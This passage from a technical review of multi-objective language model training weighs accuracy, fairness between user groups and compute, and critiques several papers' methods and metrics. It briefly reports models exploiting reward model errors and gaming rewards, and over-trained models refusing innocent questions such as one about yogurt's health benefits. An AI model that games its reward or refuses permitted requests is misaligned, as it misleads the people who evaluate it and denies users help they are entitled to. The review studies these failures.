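|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.1% | 50.1% |
| 1 and 0 | 73.5% | 86.7% |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 73.5% | 86.4% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 72.5% | 87.3% |
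| 0.25 and 0.75 | 71.9% | 87.7% |
| 0 and 1 | 72.7% | 88.4% |

Training made the answers far more engaging, but changing the weights afterwards moved accuracy by only 1.6 points, about as much as it varies between repeated runs. Shen and colleagues describe this as smooth control with limited interference, but a simpler reading is that the two heads learned nearly the same behaviour.

Their other control had a larger effect. The model proposes five versions of each step, and a separate scoring model picks one. With the untrained model, picking steps for accuracy raised accuracy from 68.5% to 79.9% and lowered engagement from 51.3% to 45.5%. Picking them for engagement raised engagement to 71.9% and accuracy to 70.1%. But this guided generation took four times as long as unguided sampling, so it is a poor fit for a service that must also save compute.

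### Predicting the weights from the prompt

Many users have no idea which weights they want. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, train a small adapter that reads the prompt and predicts suitable weights. It learns from existing preference data:

1. Take the answer that people preferred and score it with every reward model.
2. Convert the scores $r_k$ into target weights, $w_k = e^{r_k/\tau} / \sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}$, where a lower $\tau$ makes the weights more lopsided.
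3. Train the adapter to predict these weights from the prompt alone.

The predictions can then set the reward weights during training, or serve as a default for users who don't supply their own.

The second step assumes that an answer scores highest on the objective that mattered most, but this can fail. Suppose the preferred answer scores 2 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and the rejected one scores 2 and −1. The two are equally helpful, so harmlessness must have decided the preference, yet at $\tau = 1$ the adapter's targets are 0.73 for helpfulness and 0.27 for harmlessness. Computing the targets from the difference between the two answers' scores would avoid this.

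The adapter also gives the same weights to everyone who asks the same question. It can learn that a simple question needs a short answer, but it can't distinguish the tenant on a phone from the caseworker. It therefore works better as a default than as a replacement for letting users choose the weights.

### Does a higher weight raise its objective?

Someone who raises the weight on accuracy expects accuracy to rise. For ideal policies this follows from a short argument. Let $V$ be the results of the best policy for weights $w$, and $V'$ the results of the best policy after the first weight rises by $\delta$ while the others stay the same. Each policy is the best for its own weights, so

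$$w\cdot V \;\ge\; w\cdot V', \qquad w\cdot V' + \delta V_1' \;\ge\; w\cdot V + \delta V_1$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $V_1' \ge V_1$.

Raising an objective's weight can make its results worse when training has a KL penalty and the weights must sum to 1, because the other weights fall. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to give a good answer, with rewards of 1 and 2 on two objectives, or a bad one, with rewards of 0 and 0, and $\beta = 1$. With equal weights, the good answer's total reward is 1.5, and the trained model gives it 82% of the time. With all the weight on the first objective, the total is 1 and the share falls to 73%, so the first objective gets worse even though its weight has doubled. This can happen when objectives mostly agree, and it may partly explain an odd result from MAHALO. Full weight on helpfulness gave a helpfulness score of 63.1%. An even split between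 helpfulness and honesty gave 64.1%, and an even split between honesty and truthfulness, which gave helpfulness no weight, gave 63.3%. These differences are small enough to be noise.

Changing the weights may also have little effect on a model's answers. In *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) found that MO-ODPO, a DPO method that writes the weights into the prompt, produced answers with heavily overlapping rewards under different weights. They add a loss that makes each answer more probable under its own weights than under randomly drawn ones. Any recognisable difference between answers can lower this loss, even a useless one such as a stock phrase, so the ordinary preference losses are still needed to make the answers change in the right way.

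Papers often summarise control with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of settings in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. MOC scored a perfect 1.00 on both of its tasks. RiC scored 0.78 on humour and helpfulness, with 6 of 55 pairs in the wrong order. He et al. say that MOC significantly outperformed every baseline here, but the separately trained models also scored 1.00, although they were tested on only five settings.

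A perfect tau doesn't guarantee a useful control. It ignores distance, so a model whose accuracy rises by a hundredth of a point at each setting also scores 1.00. MOC's version ranks the balance between the rewards, so moving from rewards of (5, 5) to (4, 2) counts as a successful shift towards the first objective even though both fell. A more informative test would go as follows:

1. Choose about ten weight vectors, including some that training never used, and run them all on the same questions.
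2. Plot each objective separately against its own weight, with the variation between repeated runs.
3. Compare the range with that of models trained on one objective each, and compare a few settings in the middle with dedicated runs.
4. Repeat the test on questions where the objectives conflict.
5. Score the answers again with reward models that training did not use.

Rescoring the answers with a new reward model can change the conclusion. When Lee and colleagues did this, MAESTRO stayed ahead but RiC's front collapsed. They also found that, on one dataset, models with a high weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The new reward model penalised these refusals, which the training reward had favoured.

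Changing the trade-off setting sometimes has little effect. With one pair of rewards for summaries, MAESTRO gave almost the same answers at every setting, and even separately trained models differed only slightly. A developer can check for this before training by scoring pairs of the starting model's answers with both rewards. The harmlessness and helpfulness rewards scored the same answer higher in only 26% of pairs, a strong conflict. The two summary rewards did so in 44% of pairs, close to the 50% expected of unrelated rewards.

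### Effort settings as a compute dial

The main experiments with MOC, MAHALO and MAESTRO concerned qualities such as humour, harmlessness and engagement, and none treated token count as an objective. Commercial reasoning models do offer control over compute, through a widely used effort setting with levels such as low, medium and high. This setting resembles the length targets that Aggarwal and Welleck put into the prompt, but a level doesn't specify how many tokens an answer will use, how much accuracy those tokens will add, or what reward, if any, taught the model to respond to it. Developers have to measure the token use and the accuracy gain on their own service's questions.

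Suppose the tenancy service tests three levels and gets these results. The last two columns show the cost per question at 1 cent per 1,000 tokens, each with a different price for a wrong answer.

| Effort | Accuracy | Tokens | Cost if an error costs 50 cents | Cost if an error costs $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 600 | 10.6 cents | 100.6 cents |
| Medium | 86% | 1,500 | 8.5 cents | 71.5 cents |
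| High | 88% | 4,000 | 10.0 cents | 64.0 cents |

Medium is the best choice for routine questions, but high is best for a caseworker whose mistakes are ten times as serious, so no single balance can suit both users.

### Should users be able to adjust fairness?

One reason to let people adjust fairness is that they disagree about what it means. Demographic parity and equalised odds can require different behaviour, and a developer who builds in one of them makes that choice for everyone. Another reason is that circumstances differ, as in Amazon's product search. Shen and colleagues argue that adjustable objectives can help systems accommodate different values and support fairer deployment across groups with different priorities, but they warn that badly chosen settings can cause harm.

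The case against such a control is that it may harm people other than the person who sets it. If a native speaker lowers the weight on equal accuracy, they lose nothing, but non-native speakers get worse answers. The setting also doesn't make sense for one user, because a gap between groups is a property of the whole service. Even a control that applied only to one user's questions could do harm. For example, an employer who uses a model to screen applicants could turn fairness off without the applicants knowing.

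These arguments concern two kinds of fairness. One is giving people with different tastes answers that suit them, such as blunt or cautious replies. Users should control this kind, since each choice affects mainly the person who makes it. The other is equal quality for different groups. Whoever is accountable for the service should set a limit on the gap in quality between groups, and users should not be able to loosen it.

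That limit has to account for how people use the other controls. Suppose short answers are right 80% of the time and long ones 90%, for native and non-native speakers alike. If native speakers choose long answers 80% of the time and non-native speakers do so 30% of the time, their accuracies are 88% and 83%. The model treats both groups identically at each setting, but their accuracies still differ by 5 points. Whether this is unfair depends on why the choices differ. The gap is unfair if non-native speakers choose fewer long answers because the settings menu is only in English, but not if they prefer short ones.

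Adjustable models also take more work to audit. Confirming a 2-point limit for one model took about 1,700 questions from each group, so checking 11 settings separately would take about 18,700 per group. Offering three or four fixed settings would keep most of the benefit for users and require about a third as many questions.

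## Training for accuracy, fairness and compute together

None of the experiments described so far trains a language model for accuracy, equal treatment of groups and low compute at once. The GDPO maths runs traded accuracy against answer length, and FARO limited how unevenly a reward model could agree with different groups. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) recommends future work on training for usefulness, safety and fairness together, but that recommendation does not include the compute spent per answer.

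Claims about all three goals therefore have to rest on evidence about pairs of goals, and that evidence can mislead. Suppose one model is accurate and fair but gives long answers, a second is accurate and brief but much worse for non-native speakers, and a third is brief and fair but often wrong. Each pair of goals is then achievable, but none of these models achieves all three.

For accuracy and fairness, Du and colleagues offer a technique that could carry over to larger models. They trained text classifiers to detect toxic comments and recognise medical occupations, using MGDA to combine an accuracy gradient with a fairness gradient. A small batch may contain nobody from some group, which makes its fairness gradient misleading, so they replaced each gradient with a running average:

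$$\bar g_t = \beta\,\bar g_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient from batch $t$ and $\beta$ is the share of the old average that training keeps. At $\beta = 0.9$, a batch without non-native speakers contributes only a tenth of its gradient to the average. Du and colleagues report a larger hypervolume on test data than the methods they compared it with. But their experiments use classifiers, which don't write answers, so they don't involve a trade-off with answer length.

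Fairness and compute have the least evidence of the three pairs of objectives. Researchers have mostly measured how changes made for other reasons affect bias, instead of training for both objectives.

### Does longer reasoning reduce bias?

A length reward shortens a model's reasoning. If reasoning makes answers fairer, saving tokens could therefore increase bias.

Some results suggest that removing reasoning to save compute would make a model less accurate and more biased. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on BBQ's ambiguous questions, where the right answer is "unknown". With reasoning, the model scored 84.3% for accuracy and 6.6 for bias. Without it, accuracy fell to 26.1% and bias rose to 13.1. The effect on bias varied by topic. Reasoning reduced bias about physical appearance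 from 34.1 to 16.0 but raised bias about religion from 3.0 to 5.8.

That comparison probably exaggerates the value of long reasoning. Without its reasoning, the model scored below the 33% expected from guessing at random among three options. It had learned to reason before answering, and skipping that step may have kept it from answering properly.

*Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?* (2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on the same benchmark. The reasoning models were more accurate when the text contained the answer, but not correspondingly less biased. Their advantage shrank on ambiguous questions, particularly those about age, appearance, nationality and social class.

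*Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) used matched pairs of cases that differ only in the person's group. Thinking created about five times as many mismatches between the paired answers as it resolved. In one example from census data, Qwen3-32B gave both cases the same answer without thinking but different answers with it, and its reasoning contained gender stereotypes.

The five-to-one ratio can be misleading if most pairs match to begin with. Suppose 900 of 1,000 pairs match when the model answers without thinking. If thinking creates mismatches in 10% of those and resolves 18% of the other 100, it creates 90 mismatches and resolves 18. A mismatched pair is then more likely to change than a matching pair, but the total number of mismatches still rises from 100 to 172, so thinking makes unequal treatment more common overall.

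These studies disagree partly because they measure different things. A model can get better at answering "unknown" while becoming less consistent between two versions of a case. The studies also compare reasoning with no reasoning, or one kind of model with another. A length reward usually makes a smaller change than either of these differences, because it shortens the reasoning without removing it.

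Comparing a model's long and short answers wouldn't show how a length reward affects bias either. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied a different kind of bias, in which a model's own values distort its numerical estimates. In most of the models, longer reasoning was associated with less distortion. But the models also reasoned for longer when their first estimate fell on the side of a threshold that went against their values. The length was partly a result of the estimate, so shortening the reasoning might not have the effect that the correlation suggests. A better test would compare the same model's answers to matched pairs before and after training with a length reward.

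### Do compressed models treat groups less equally?

Developers can also reduce the compute needed for each token. Quantisation stores a model's parameters with fewer bits, which cuts a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 GB at 16 bits to 3.5 GB at 4 bits. Pruning removes some of the parameters.

*How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared three quantisation methods on four models, two of them DeepSeek reasoning versions. The table shows how much the rate of positive decisions differs between groups, in points. An asterisk marks a significant change from the original model.

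| Method and bits per parameter | DeepSeek-Llama | DeepSeek-Qwen | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 0.4 | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| AWQ, 3 bits | 1.6 | 2.4 | 9.9* | 8.0* |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 6.0* | 0.4 | 0.4* | 1.0 |
| AWQ, 8 bits | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.6* | 7.0* |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.2* | 2.0 |
| GPTQ, 8 bits | 2.0 | 1.4 | 13.8* | 4.0 |
| SQ, 4 bits | 8.2* | 1.0 | 6.9 | 2.6 |

The paper concludes that quantisation harms fairness, but its results are mixed. The gap grew in 17 of the 24 cases and shrank in five, and three of the nine significant changes were decreases. The gap also didn't grow steadily with compression. GPTQ at 8 bits more than doubled Llama's gap, while GPTQ at 4 bits, which compresses the model more, almost closed it. A smaller gap isn't always an improvement, because a model that gives everyone the same decision has no gap.

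The same paper also found that stronger quantisation consistently made the models' written answers more likely to favour one group, but changed measures based on answer probabilities by less than 2%. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026), which used 13 benchmarks, similarly warns that quantisation can increase or reduce bias.

Pruning may be riskier. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) cites two direct comparisons from 2024 that support this, one for protected groups and one for trustworthiness in general. It also cites earlier evidence that moderate pruning need not increase bias, but that heavy pruning produced disparities for particular groups.

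*Fair-GPTQ* (2025) optimises for both compression and fairness. It extends GPTQ, which rounds a model's parameters in steps and adjusts those not yet rounded to compensate for the errors. Fair-GPTQ adds a constraint on bias to this calculation, aimed at stereotypes about gender, race and religion. It works on a finished model, so a developer could apply it after training for accuracy and length. Whether or not they use it, developers should measure the accuracy gap on the compressed model that users will get.

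### Cheap fine-tuning

Taraghi and colleagues studied a third kind of saving, in the compute needed for training. Parameter-efficient methods leave the original model unchanged and train a small addition to it. LoRA adds small matrices to the model's layers, and IA³ learns factors that scale some of the model's internal values. Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning learn artificial tokens that go in front of the user's text.

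The researchers applied these four methods to Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, training them on ordinary, harmless conversations. They varied the dataset, the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the choice between DPO and supervised fine-tuning, and they ran each setting three times. After they discarded 29 failed or badly damaged models, 235 remained. They tested safety with 330 harmful requests and fairness with nearly 16,000 BBQ questions.

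The table shows standardised effect sizes for changes from the original models. On the scale Taraghi and colleagues use, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A dash means the change was not significant.

| Method | Safety | Accuracy on ambiguous questions | Accuracy when the text contains the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | – | 0.62 lower | – |
| IA³ | 0.64 higher | – | – |
| Prompt-Tuning | 0.73 lower | 0.63 lower | 0.82 lower |
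| P-Tuning | 0.72 lower | 0.86 lower | 0.58 lower |
| All models | – | 0.54 lower | 0.39 lower |

Fairness declined more consistently than safety. In a smaller test, Prompt-Tuning lowered accuracy on ambiguous questions by 9 points with 20 artificial tokens and by 33 points with 100. LoRA lowered it by 6 or 7 points regardless of the size of its matrices. Another 96 models, trained on programming tasks, also became less safe and less accurate on ambiguous questions.

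Lower accuracy here didn't always mean more stereotyping. The 100-token models guessed far more often instead of choosing "unknown", but their guesses followed the stereotype less often. Their bias score on the same questions fell by 0.06, on a scale where 0 is unbiased and 1 is completely stereotyped.

IA³ may look like the safest choice because it changed the models very little. In one of its two settings in the smaller test, all four fairness measures changed by less than 0.001. Taraghi and colleagues show that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can make it less fair, even with a method that uses little compute. They didn't include full fine-tuning, so their results don't show that methods using little compute are less fair than those using more.

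### When one goal helps another

Training for one goal sometimes improves others. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment at OpenAI. They wrote realistic conversations that test traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction, concern for human welfare and "universal fairness", and mixed a small amount of this material into ordinary reinforcement learning. A second model started from the same point and trained with the same amount of compute, but without these conversations.

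The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, including tests of deception, reward hacking and health advice. If the training had no effect and the evaluations were independent, about half would have improved. Many of the evaluations measure related behaviour, though, so they aren't 53 separate pieces of evidence. The count also doesn't show how large the gains were.

The benefits also spread between subjects. A model that learned the traits only from health conversations showed less deception and reward hacking in other subjects. Another, trained without any health or science examples, still improved on health questions graded by doctors' criteria.

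The equal training budgets matter most here, because they show that behaviour can improve without extra training compute. The result has less bearing on the other goals. OpenAI's fairness trait means applying the same standards to different people, which doesn't guarantee equal accuracy for native and non-native speakers. The post also doesn't report answer lengths, so the better model may have used more tokens to answer. OpenAI ran the comparison itself, partly on internal tests.

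Taraghi and colleagues also found that usefulness, safety and accuracy on BBQ tended to rise and fall together across their fine-tuned models, while stereotyping on questions with a clear answer tended to move the other way. But fine-tuning could produce this result by damaging some models and making them worse at everything. Bias on ambiguous questions didn't follow this pattern, and Gemma models tended to become more biased as they became safer and more useful.

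### Is conflict unavoidable?

Two theoretical papers argue that some goals of alignment can't all be met. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose an "alignment trilemma". They claim that no RLHF system can represent a large, diverse population, withstand attacks and changing conditions, and remain affordable to train. By affordable they mean that data and compute grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. A policy $\pi$ is representative if

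$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mathcal{H}}\big[V_h(\pi)\big] - \hat V(\pi)\,\Big| \le \varepsilon$$

where $V_h(\pi)$ is the value that person $h$ places on the policy, $\mathcal{H}$ is the population, $\hat V(\pi)$ is the estimate from the reward model and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. Robustness means that the average value stays above a minimum with probability at least $1-\delta$ when conditions change.

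This definition doesn't capture fairness between groups. If 80% of tenants value a blunt reply at 1 and the other 20% value it at 0, the average is 0.8. A reward model that estimates 0.8 counts as perfectly representative, even though the policy ignores a fifth of the tenants.

Estimating an average doesn't require enormous samples either. For values between 0 and 1, a random sample of about 18,400 people is enough to estimate one policy's average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however large the population. Sahoo and colleagues say that global representation needs 10 to 100 million samples. Comparing many policies in many contexts would take more than 18,400, but the definition alone doesn't imply their figure.

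They say they prove the trilemma, but the paper gives only an informal statement and sketches of the argument. Its lower bound on training cost is proportional to

$$\frac{2^{d}}{\varepsilon^2\, n\, \delta}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe the context. If $n$ is the population size, as elsewhere in the paper, the cost falls as the population grows, which is the opposite of what they argue. They acknowledge that their worst-case reasoning may overstate the cost in particular settings. The trilemma also concerns training cost, not answer length, and robustness, not accuracy. It is a reasonable warning about small, similar groups of annotators, but it doesn't show that accuracy, equal treatment and short answers conflict.

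Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, give a real proof about a narrower problem. A defender and an attacker play a game in which one's gain is the other's loss, and an AI advises them. They prove that three conditions can't all hold:

1. The advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy.
2. In at least one game, the attacker still can't work out his.
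3. The AI can't tell the two apart, so both receive the same advice.

Finding a best strategy from scratch can be hard in a large game, but anyone who knows the defender's best strategy can find the attacker's by solving linear equations. The proof assumes that the attacker can solve these equations and any problem the defender can solve, so advice that is good enough for the defender also works for the attacker.

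Relaxing the conditions can remove the conflict. Mattsson and colleagues suggest vetting users, asking questions that only a genuine defender could easily answer, or giving less precise advice. In a related model, the AI knows facts that the players don't and can choose which to reveal. One of their examples has four equally likely situations, two in which the truth helps the defender and two in which it helps the attacker. Always announcing the truth leaves the defender's average payoff at 0.5, but announcing it only when it helps the defender raises that average to 0.75.

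The theorem has little direct bearing on accuracy, fairness and compute, because users of the tenancy service aren't opponents. Answering a non-native speaker correctly doesn't make a native speaker's answer worse. But the third condition has a parallel. If one group's questions need longer answers and the model can't recognise those questions, it has to use the same length for everyone.

### A worked design for all three goals

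The following design combines methods from earlier sections. All its numbers are invented, and it is an illustration, not a tested recipe. An answer earns 1 point for being correct. A correct answer of at most 1,000 tokens also earns a length reward of 1. Training normalises each reward separately, as in GDPO, then computes

$$A_i = m_g\, A_{\mathrm{correct},i} + w\, A_{\mathrm{length},i}$$

Here $A_{\mathrm{correct},i}$ and $A_{\mathrm{length},i}$ are the normalised rewards of answer $i$, $w$ is the length weight and $m_g$ is a multiplier for the user's group. The multiplier has to come after the normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it.

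Suppose the model answers one question from a native speaker and one from a non-native speaker eight times each. Four answers to each question are short, at about 600 tokens, and four are long, at about 2,000. The native speaker's question is simple, so three of the four answers are correct at either length. The non-native speaker's question is harder to interpret, so three long answers are correct but only two short ones. With $w = 1$ and no group multiplier, the advantages are:

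| Answer | Native speaker: number | Native speaker: advantage | Non-native speaker: number | Non-native speaker: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 3 | +1.75 | 2 | +2.34 |
| Long and correct | 3 | −0.18 | 3 | +0.18 |
| Short and wrong | 1 | −2.34 | 2 | −1.75 |
| Long and wrong | 1 | −2.34 | 1 | −1.75 |
| Average of short answers | | +0.72 | | +0.30 |
| Average of long answers | | −0.72 | | −0.30 |

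Training makes short answers more common for both users. The native speaker loses nothing, but the non-native speaker's chance of a correct answer falls from 75% with a long answer to 50% with a short one. Rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct doesn't prevent this, because in every four short answers, the added reward for the two correct ones outweighs the loss from the one extra failure.

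A developer who notices the gap might give non-native speakers a larger multiplier. The next table shows the average advantage of short answers, using the earlier values of 0.75 for a correct answer to a native speaker and 2 for a correct answer to a non-native speaker. The average advantage of long answers has the same size but the opposite sign.

| Length weight | Multiplier applied to | Native speaker | Non-native speaker |
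|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | +0.72 | +0.30 |
| 1 | Whole advantage | +0.54 | +0.60 |
| 1 | Correctness only | +0.72 | +0.06 |
| 0.25 | Nothing | +0.18 | −0.11 |
| 0.25 | Whole advantage | +0.14 | −0.21 |
| 0.25 | Correctness only | +0.18 | −0.35 |

With a length weight of 1, multiplying the whole advantage makes matters worse because it doubles the push towards short answers for non-native speakers, the group that short answers harm. The multiplier should apply only to correctness, since 0.75 and 2 are the values of a correct answer. Even then, a length weight of 1 slightly favours short answers for non-native speakers. Lowering the weight to 0.25 makes training favour longer answers for them while keeping answers to native speakers short.

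We can also work out where training would end if these two questions were typical. The next table assumes large groups of answers, no KL penalty and fixed success rates for short and long answers. Training stops changing the mix of short and long answers when both have the same average advantage, or when only one kind is left.

| Design | Accuracy, native | Accuracy, non-native | Gap in points | Average tokens |
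|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 | 1,300 |
| Length weight 1, no multiplier | 75% | 50% | 25 | 600 |
| Length weight 0.25, no multiplier | 75% | 72.4% | 2.6 | 850 |
| Length weight 0.25, multiplier on correctness | 75% | 74.4% | 0.6 | 870 |

In the third row, about a tenth of the answers to non-native speakers stay short. Length rewards become rarer as short answers do, and separate normalisation gives rare rewards more weight. Doubling the value of correctness cuts the share of short answers to about 2%. Compared with the second row, the final design uses 270 more tokens per question, which cost 0.27 cents at the tenancy service's prices. It also raises overall accuracy by almost 5 points, worth about 2.4 cents.

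Another solution is to set a token limit that suits each question. If the non-native speaker's question had a limit of 2,000 tokens, every correct answer would earn the length reward and training would favour the long ones. Scaling the length reward by the share of correct answers, as the Adaptive Length Penalty does with its penalty, wouldn't be enough. At a weight of 1, the average advantage of short answers would fall from 0.30 to 0.10, so training would still favour them.

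A real run would need to estimate the gap from more than one batch. Averaging over 50 batches of 100 users cuts the estimate's standard error from nearly 10 points to about 1.4, if accuracy changes little over those batches. The developer should also return both multipliers to 1 once the gap is within its limit, and log accuracy by group and answer length to see whether short answers are causing the gap.

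The design needs group labels only during training. After that, the model has to predict from the question itself whether a longer answer would help. If it can't, the best single policy at the service's prices is to give everyone long answers, which closes the gap but raises the average length to 2,000 tokens.

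## Measuring and comparing trade-offs

Two models are easy to compare when one dominates the other. Most experiments, however, produce a set of results for each method, from several weight vectors or checkpoints, and each set is usually better than the other at some trade-offs. Researchers then reduce each set to a score, and the choice of score can determine which method ranks higher.

### Hypervolume and its reference point

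The most common score is hypervolume, the volume of the region that a set of results dominates. It is measured from a reference point that is worse than the results on every objective:

$$\mathrm{HV}(P,r)=\mathrm{volume}\Big(\bigcup_{p\in P}[r,p]\Big)$$

Here $P$ is the set of results, $r$ is the reference point and $[r,p]$ is the box with $r$ and $p$ at opposite corners. Where boxes overlap, the shared part counts once.

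Suppose system A has two results, (0.9, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.6), and system B has one, (0.8, 0.5). Higher is better on both objectives.

| System | Hypervolume from (0, 0) | Hypervolume from (0.5, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.18 + 0.36 − 0.12 = 0.42 | 0.04 + 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.08 |
| B | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 |

A scores higher than B with the first reference point but lower with the second. Each of A's results is weak on one objective, so moving the reference point closer removes most of the area that each result adds. *Dominance Move* (2017) gives a similar example, in which one set scores 44 against the other's 40, and then 48 against 49.

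Hypervolume is useful because it reflects both how close the results are to the true front and how widely they spread (*The Hypervolume Indicator*, 2020). If one set dominates every point that another set dominates, its hypervolume is at least as large. *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) proves that, in some situations, for a fixed number of results, the set with the largest hypervolume is the best possible approximation of the whole front.

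The usual rule puts the reference point slightly below the worst results. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) takes the lowest value on each objective among the non-dominated results and subtracts a tenth of their range. In the example this gives (0.57, 0.16), and B beats A by 0.078 to 0.025. Lee and colleagues follow almost the same rule for MAESTRO, but take the lowest value over every method's results, including dominated ones. A poor third system can then change the winner. If system C scores (0.1, 0.05), the reference point moves to (0.02, −0.005) and A beats B by 0.41 to 0.39, although neither has changed. For the same reason, MAESTRO's hypervolume of 10.59 isn't comparable with a figure from another paper.

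Hypervolume also depends on the number of results. On a straight front from (0, 1) to (1, 0), five evenly spaced results have a hypervolume of 0.375 from the origin, and eleven have 0.45. A method can therefore gain 20% just by having more points on the same front. On one task, MOC led the separately trained models by at most 15%, with eleven results to their five.

The scale used for each objective can also change how models rank by hypervolume. Suppose model P has an accuracy of 0.8 at 2,000 tokens per answer, model Q has 0.5 at 1,000, and the reference point is zero accuracy at 4,000 tokens. If we multiply accuracy by tokens saved, P scores 1,600 and Q scores 1,500. If we instead count each halving of the token count as one unit saved, P scores 0.8 and Q scores 1.0.

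Stating who should choose which system is often more useful and needs no reference point. B is the better choice for anyone who gives the first objective between a third and three quarters of the weight, and A is better for everyone else.

### Averages and other scores

Lu and colleagues average each objective over all the checkpoints on a run's front, which can penalise a run for finding an extra trade-off. Suppose one run's front is a single checkpoint with an accuracy of 0.80 and a brevity of 0.60. A second run finds the same checkpoint and another with an accuracy of 0.30 and a brevity of 0.90, which joins the front because it is briefer. The second run's averages are 0.55 and 0.75, so its equally weighted score is 0.65, compared with 0.70 for the first run. But the second run is at least as useful, because a developer can ignore the extra checkpoint. Its hypervolume, measured from (0,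 0), is 0.57, compared with 0.48 for the first run. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a better average doesn't guarantee a better front, and they also plot the fronts.

Other scores for an adjustable model depend on the weights that users give it. Lee and colleagues weighted each model's rewards by the weights it was given, then calculated the mean, the lowest value, and the gap between the highest and lowest values across eleven weight vectors. The table shows their results for summaries, averaged over five seeds.

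| Method | Hypervolume | Mean weighted reward | Lowest weighted reward | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 0.92 | 0.33 | −0.27 | 1.96 |
| Bone Soups | 1.47 | 0.65 | −0.18 | 2.26 |
| RiC | 1.32 | 0.33 | −0.24 | 1.32 |
| Panacea | 0.79 | 0.67 | −0.62 | 3.14 |
| MAESTRO | 1.48 | 0.60 | −0.28 | 2.15 |

Each score ranks a different method first, so a paper that reported only one score could make any of four of the five methods look best, depending on which score it chose. Panacea has the lowest hypervolume but the highest mean, probably because a few very high rewards at one end of its range outweigh poor ones at the other. RiC has the smallest gap mainly because its best setting scores only about 1.1, the lowest of the five methods.

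### A case study in noise

Lu and colleagues trained their fixed-weight baselines twice, once to test the hypervolume factor and once to test the gradient-based rule for adjusting weights. For the second set of runs, they used a decaying learning rate, left the KL penalty out of the rewards and effectively removed the cap on each update. Under GRPO, the accuracy-focused baseline scored 83.2% with 701 tokens in the first set and 83.6% with 831 in the second. Its answers were therefore 130 tokens longer in the second set, even though the model, objective weights and data were the same. By comparison, the gradient-based rule produced answers 181 tokens shorter than that baseline's.

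The efficiency-focused baseline changed even more. Each cell gives accuracy, tokens per answer and clarity.

| Algorithm | Fixed weights, first settings | Fixed weights, second settings | Gradient-based rule, second settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.7% / 650 / 97.0% | 83.5% / 842 / 95.0% | 83.6% / 650 / 98.0% |
| REINFORCE | 77.8% / 676 / 98.5% | 75.5% / 1,361 / 82.5% | 80.2% / 1,202 / 86.8% |
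| RLOO | 83.0% / 565 / 96.7% | 83.0% / 824 / 94.0% | 82.0% / 701 / 98.0% |

Running the baselines under the rule's own settings was a reasonable way to isolate its effect, and the rule usually did better than them under those settings. But a developer choosing a method would compare the rule with the best fixed-weight run. Compared with the first column, the rule performs about the same under GRPO. Under RLOO, it is less accurate and uses more tokens, but its answers are slightly clearer. Under REINFORCE, it gains 2.4 points of accuracy, but its answers are 78% longer and much less clear.

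The accuracy figures are also uncertain because the test was small. Even on all 500 problems in MATH500, a score of 83% would have a standard error of 1.7 points, and Lu and colleagues tested on only some of them. Comparing two models on the same problems reduces the uncertainty a little. If exactly one of the two is right on 10% of 500 problems, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 points, while the largest accuracy gain from the hypervolume factor was 1.8 points.

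Lu and colleagues also had to reimplement PAMA, because its code wasn't public. Under GRPO it scored 36.0% with 1,936 tokens, and its accuracy stayed between 34% and 38% under all three algorithms and both settings. The limit was 2,048 tokens, so many answers were probably cut off before reaching a result. PAMA learns only from answers that are above average on every objective, so training may hardly have changed the starting model. A score 47 points below the simplest baseline suggests a failed run, so it is weak evidence about how a working version of PAMA would compare.

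### Scoring with the training reward

A reward model used in training is a poor measure of the result, because the policy may have learned to exploit its errors. In the translation experiment by Ichihara and colleagues, for example, the readability reward rose sharply even though a separate judge rated the output as worse than before.

Such errors can also affect every method in a comparison. When Lee and colleagues scored existing answers with new reward models, refusals of innocent questions lowered every method's scores for both harmlessness and helpfulness. This happened on one dataset but not on the other, whose prompts were harmful. A reward model that works on one set of questions may therefore fail on another.

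*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents a method for identifying what a reward model rewards. A language model reads answers from successive checkpoints and suggests plain-language descriptions of what is changing. The method then keeps the few descriptions that best explain the reward. With popular open-source reward models, these explained over 90% of the reward's behaviour. In a case study on safety, the method revealed that training was also making the model more likely to discuss illegal acts.

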